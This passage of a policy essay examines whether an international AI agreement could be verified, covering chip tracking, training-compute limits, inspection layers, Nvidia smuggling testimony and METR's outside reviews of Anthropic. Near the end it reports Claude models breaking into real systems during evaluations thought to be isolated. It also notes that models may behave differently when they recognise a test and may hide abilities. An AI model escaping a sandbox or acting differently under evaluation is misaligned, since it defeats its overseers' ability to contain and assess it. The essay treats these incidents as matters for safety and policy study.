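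Vaynman and Volpe call the last group the "dead zone". Of its five technologies, only biotechnology has an arms control treaty. They count that treaty as support for their theory because its members cannot verify compliance. This is reasonable, but a theory that fits both failed talks and a signed treaty is hard to refute.

The two papers also disagree about why the superpowers failed to freeze their missile forces in 1964 but limited them in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe argue that the missiles had become easier to tell apart from space rockets, because the Soviet Union had moved them into underground silos while still launching the rockets from well-known pads. If satellites made the difference, better sensors might make an AI agreement workable, but if the silos did, governments may have to change how companies build and use AI so that outsiders can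 recognise a violation.

### Where does advanced AI belong?

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone and expect that efforts to control it will face "insurmountable challenges". Military and civilian systems will probably look the same unless inspectors can examine their inner workings. Armed forces and companies will also use AI for so many purposes that examining one system could expose many others. Writing about autonomous weapons for the Hoover Institution, Lena Trabucco argues that inspectors could count chemical weapons stocks and watch their destruction, but algorithms leave few physical traces.

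This seems right for a ban on military AI but too pessimistic for a limit on training. If a limit covers every training run above a certain size, inspectors don't need to know whether the model is for a hospital or an army. Coe and Vaynman describe a similar option between the world wars, when governments could have banned all motor vehicles, civilian as well as military. Cheating would have been easier to detect, but the economy would have had to do without trucks. A training limit has the same drawback, since it would also hold back models that might have done a great deal of good.

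Coe and Vaynman do not discuss AI, but their reasoning probably implies that limits on data centres would be easier to verify than limits on the work inside them. A very large data centre needs a huge building and a great deal of electricity, so states might limit the size or number of such sites without inspectors, as they did with battleships. But satellite images can't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. To check a training limit, inspectors would need access to sites that also hold model weights, customers' data and perhaps military work. The conflict between transparency and security would be severe, particularly between the United States and China, because each would suspect the other's inspectors of stealing its technology.

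*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) uses the nuclear and chemical treaties as models for controlling AI chips. The sensor at the Soviet missile factory may be a better model, because it checked one thing and revealed little else. An AI agreement would need a similarly narrow check on training runs.

A neutral inspectorate could also help if it reported only whether a member had complied. Both governments would have to trust it to report a breach and to keep everything else secret. Because the CIA infiltrated the inspections in Iraq, China would have good reason to demand a say in choosing the inspectors.

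Outside testing raises a milder version of the same problem. Each government could test its own companies' models and give the other only the results. This would protect the models, but each government would have to trust the other's tests. Incident reports reveal less if they leave out the details of how a system failed.

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do with them instead of what they possess. Other governments could then watch for the effects of a forbidden act without inspecting anyone's computers. This might work for a ban on AI attacks against hospitals or power grids, where the victims would notice the damage, although they might struggle to prove who was responsible. It would not work for a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, since the first visible sign of a breach could be the launch.

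## Could breaches of an AI agreement be detected in time?

Governments could probably spot a new data centre that could train a leading model in a month. A site with a few thousand chips would be much harder to find, and rival governments have no tested way to confirm what the chips in a known data centre are doing. It is harder still to check whether a model is safe or what a government uses it for.

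### Chips, buildings and electricity

A large training run needs specialised chips, a building to hold them and a lot of electricity, and outsiders can track all three to some extent. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The other 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

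Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI had matched only 15% of the chips to particular buildings, using permits, company documents and satellite images, though it was looking for just the largest sites.

A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts around the clock, roughly as much as 8,000 American homes, and its cooling equipment looks out of place on a building of that size. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect satellite detection to become unreliable below about 10,000 H100s. But the largest site the program missed used only 3.2 megawatts, so the true limit could be much lower, and intelligence agencies may see more than public researchers can. Deliberate hiding makes detection harder, and Koopmanschap and Barten would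 not rule out a concealed site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s.

Electricity records become less useful at about the same point. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, few enough that inspectors could look into each one. But millions of ordinary businesses use as much electricity as a site with 100 chips.

### How long would a secret run take?

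The length of a training run is

*t* = *C* / (*N* × *s*)

where *C* is the number of operations in the run, *N* the number of chips and *s* the useful operations each chip does in a second. An H100 can in theory do about 10¹⁵ of the 16-bit operations common in training each second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so 4 × 10¹⁴ is a reasonable figure for *s*. A run of 10²⁶ operations on 100,000 chips then takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. On 1,000 chips it takes about 8 years.

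Newer chips and better algorithms shorten these times. Nvidia rates its Blackwell B200 at about 2.25 times the speed of the H100. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute a language model needs to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that rate continued for two years, developers would need an eighth as much compute. The table shows how long it would take to train a model that once needed 10²⁶ operations.

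| Number of chips | H100s | B200s | B200s and two years of better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 13 days | 1.6 days |
| 10,000 | 9.5 months | 4 months | 16 days |
| 1,000 | 8 years | 3.5 years | 5 months |

A government with 1,000 hidden H100s would probably give up before the training run finished. With newer chips and better algorithms, it could finish in five months at a site that satellites would probably miss. The eight-month figure for algorithmic progress comes from models released up to 2023, so the current pace could be faster or slower.

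The last column also describes runs that a fixed limit would allow, since they use only 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering the limit when broad tests of ability show that a model matches an earlier one with less compute. But each reduction brings smaller sites within the rule, and inspectors are least likely to find those.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight existing proposals. Four of them cap training compute, at levels ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference. A violator with 1,000 H100s could exceed the lowest cap in 29 days, while one with 100,000 H100s would need more than nine months to exceed the highest.

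In the repeated game described earlier, a victim had about two months to respond when the gain from cheating was large. A hidden site with 100,000 chips might take a year or more to build, so other governments would have a chance to notice it before training began. At a declared site the chips are already running, and a 13-day training run could start and finish between monthly visits. Declared sites therefore need continuous monitoring.

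### Six ways to watch a known data centre

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle check compliance on its own. The paper draws on earlier research and 18 expert interviews, and considers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

| Layer | What it observes | How ready it is | Secrets at risk |
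|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Records of each chip's work | Basic versions are common, but hard security problems remain | Models, code and data |
| Devices on the links between chips | Data that chips exchange | Needs research; the strongest versions need new hardware | Models, code and data |
| Sensors outside chips | Power use and other physical signs, to compare with declared work | Needs research and secure computers for repeating samples of the work | Little from the sensors, but code and data from the samples |
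| Whistleblower programmes | What employees know | Could start soon | Whatever an employee reveals |
| Interviews with staff | What employees know | Could start soon | Answers that stray beyond the agreement |
| National intelligence | Whatever agencies can collect | Already exists | Anything the agencies find |

Baker and colleagues want the technical layers to analyse this material confidentially, so that a device would release a verdict without revealing the model. The secrets in the first three rows would then be at risk mainly if the device was faulty or one side had tampered with it. Both governments would have to trust the same device, and each would suspect the other of building a back door. Baker and colleagues expect violators could get around the technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems.

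The layers that rely on employees work better against large projects. Suppose each person who knows about a violation independently has a 1% chance of reporting it. If 100 people know, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them reports it. If 10 people know, the chance is just under 10%. But employees influence one another, and in a country where reporting means prison, all 100 may stay silent.

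Baker and colleagues call the six layers "largely independent". If they failed independently and each had a 40% chance of catching a violation, three layers would catch 78% of violations and six would catch 95%. But whistleblowing and interviews both fail when employees are afraid to talk, so adding interviews to whistleblowing may raise the chance of detection very little.

### Intrusive inspections now or discreet ones later

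The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, posted a similar review, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), in June 2025. Most of the methods it covers also need years of research. But Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about an agreement that governments need soon, because physical access can often replace missing technology. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and put up security cameras with existing technology.

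The two reviews mostly agree about the technology but differ in what they expect of governments. Scher and Thiergart assume that leaders are alarmed enough to let foreign inspectors in. Baker and colleagues look for methods that would protect secrets. This aim is more realistic, because governments have often refused inspections that revealed too much, but those methods do not exist yet.

Scher and Thiergart also worry more about small sites. Developers are learning to train one model across several places, so data centres with about 5,000 chips each might together complete a large training run. They would therefore track chips from the factory instead of searching for buildings. They would also consider limiting how much data can leave each group of, say, 128 chips. The group could still send answers to users but could not efficiently join a larger training run. Inspectors could check this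 limit without seeing any code.

Both reviews discuss "compute accounting". The owner of a data centre declares what its chips have done, inspectors check the declarations, and the owner then shows that too little chip time is left for a banned run. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes 2.9 million chip-days on H100s. A site with 100,000 chips provides 36.5 million chip-days a year, so inspectors would have to account for at least 92% of them to rule out such a run. With B200s the figure would be 96.5%, rising to 99.6% if the limit fell to an eighth of its original level. Worldwide, the run would need only about 0.04% of a year's chip time on 20 million H100s, although nobody could easily combine spare hours from thousands of separate sites.

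Researchers have since worked on parts of this problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a data centre and the outside world without relying on a processor that both governments must trust. That would remove a serious obstacle, but somebody would still have to work out from the record whether the declared work was real. The method also would not cover undeclared data centres.

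*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers limiting research into better algorithms, which could make the margin in the table above shrink more slowly. Monitors could limit the damage by stopping developers from using a banned algorithm on known chips, including those in all the largest data centres, but they could not stop someone from inventing it and using it at a small secret site. Enforcing the ban might also mean scanning users' questions and models' answers for forbidden research, which would expose far more than a power meter does.

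### Chips that nobody can account for

American export controls are the closest thing to a real test of chip accounting. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and Nvidia, which designs most of them, is an American company. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), he had never acknowledged this before. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls.

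The hearing did not establish how many chips had reached China or Chinese shell companies. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, thought finding this out was the most important task and judged Huang's answers evasive. Senators asked repeatedly about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips although it had ended 2023 with only $5.7 million in cash. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed continued to receive chips from other Nvidia customers. Huang said in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips to China.

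Huang also wrote that Nvidia had deployed a system called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, but that "no company alone can stop smuggling". The Megaspeed case supports his point, since a manufacturer can refuse to sell to a customer and still lose track of chips that others resell. An AI agreement would need a record of each time a chip is resold or moved, and a government body with the power to check that record.

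Even a perfect record of where chips are would not show who is using them. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cites reports that Chinese developers were using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. The US restrictions of November 2026 on renting such chips also require licences for chip exports to those three countries and to Indonesia and Brazil. Remote use is less of a problem for a limit on training, because inspectors could count a training run wherever it took place, but the agreement would have to say which government is responsible for that run.

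Smuggling figures, if anyone had them, would in one respect exaggerate how hard it would be to count China's chips, because China has every reason to evade American export controls but under an agreement would have promised to help with the count. Still, a government might not want to declare chips it had obtained illegally, and inspectors would then start with an incomplete list, as they did with chemical weapons in Syria. The United States could offer not to punish anyone for smuggled chips that China declared by a set date. That would be unpopular in the Senate, but without it the first inventory might omit the chips that inspectors most need to find. China also makes some AI chips itself, so records from Nvidia and Taiwanese factories would not cover its whole stock.

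New chips are easier to track than old ones. Only three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-speed memory that leading AI chips need, so inspectors could follow chips from a small number of factories. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) compares ways to check where chips go afterwards. Visits by inspectors are established but invasive. A newer method measures how quickly a chip answers a signal, which reveals much less than a visit does. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of it. Scher and Thiergart caution that this works only if the secret key that identifies the chip stays secure.

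*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* also suggests using export controls to try out checks for a later AI agreement. This is sensible because the United States could start without a treaty. But China would not trust a system that Washington designed to deny it chips, so a trial might show that the technology works without making an agreement more likely.

### How far did METR get?

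Inspectors could know the size of every training run and still not know whether the resulting models were safe. Baker and colleagues accept this and point out that someone has to show separately that a technical rule, such as a maximum score on a dangerous-capability test, deals with the danger.

METR's work at Anthropic is probably the best evidence of what an outside reviewer can establish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined the company's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from models pursuing aims their developers did not intend. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but it removed nothing.

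Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of its safeguards and training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Access to confidential material therefore improved their assessment but did not make them certain of it.

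Anthropic then let METR see much more. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. Under the new terms, Anthropic could not veto what METR published and could redact only certain narrow kinds of information, according to Sizov (2026), writing in Ukrainian for InternetUA. Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. It disclosed that this time Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers.

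METR could still publish its main conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If a treaty had attached a duty to that threshold, a developer and an inspector could have seen the same evidence and disagreed in good faith about whether the duty applied. A rival government would have had to decide whom to believe without seeing most of the evidence.

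### Was the test sound?

A developer can also be wrong about its own tests. After Claude models broke into real systems during evaluations that Anthropic thought were isolated, the company searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. In August, staff collecting material for METR found those transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). METR's request apparently led to the discovery, which is a good argument for outside review even when the reviewers do not find the problem themselves.

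Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this among its limitations, along with the possibility that models have hidden abilities stronger than the company believes. More inspectors would not help, because nobody yet knows how to rule out either problem.

Researchers have made more progress on the narrower question of whether the model that testers examined is the one answering users. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system that lets a company commit to one model and then prove cryptographically that this model produced a given answer. Anthropic thinks such proofs could help verify rules on the pace of AI development. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a proof adds 70 to 95 times the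 computation needed for the answer itself. Proving every answer would be impractical, but if inspectors demanded proof for a random one in a thousand, total computation would rise by roughly 7 to 10%.

FlashProve could help a government to show that it had deployed a treaty-following agent, but not that it ran no other models.

### Which promises could governments check today?

The four kinds of AI commitment appear below in order of how well other governments could check them now.

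| Commitment | What others could check now | What they could not check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Outside testing before release | Whether approved testers examined the model and signed a report | Whether the tests were sound |
| 2. Limits on large training runs | Whether new large sites exist, and how many chips are at sites they can visit | What known chips are doing, and whether small sites exist |
| 3. Incident reporting | Incidents that harm someone outside the laboratory | Incidents that a laboratory keeps to itself |
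| 4. Bans on particular uses | Some attacks, after the damage | Secret military use, and often who was responsible |

Outside testing is the easiest commitment to verify because a public release is hard to hide and the testers can confirm that they did their work. But this shows only that the testing took place, not that the models are safe. A government could comply fully while its companies released dangerous models with signed reports. A rule about releases would also not cover models that a company or an army used only internally.

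A complete pause would be easier to check than a limit. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest switching off chips whose work inspectors can't verify and checking that they stay off. Inspectors would not need to know what the chips had been computing. The owners would lose all use of the chips, including for work unrelated to frontier AI, so governments would probably accept this only for a short time or for part of a site.

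Training limits could rank first if research on network devices and sensors succeeds, because a count of operations leaves less room for argument than a judgement about safety. Governments could test the technology through trial inspections at a few data centres whose owners volunteer. Each owner would run a mixture of permitted and forbidden work, and inspectors would have to identify the forbidden work without being told which it was. Specialists from both countries should try to defeat the equipment, and a separate team should record what secrets the inspectors learned.

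The trials would have to measure false alarms as well as missed violations. If inspectors checked 500 large sites every month and each check had a 1% chance of a false alarm, they would raise about 60 false alarms a year. A method with that error rate could still help inspectors decide where to look more closely, but no government should resume training because of a single alarm.

Breaches of incident-reporting rules could become easier to detect than breaches of training limits if developers kept tamper-resistant records of their agents' actions and let reviewers search a random sample. Anthropic's experience suggests starting with a simpler test, in which reviewers hide a few invented incidents in the records and see how many the developer's own search finds. The United States and China could each run this test domestically and exchange only the scores.

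Bans on use will probably remain the hardest to verify. To confirm that AI can't launch a state's nuclear weapons, inspectors would need access to some of the state's most secret systems. Better chip counts would not help, because an AI able to launch the weapons might need very few chips.
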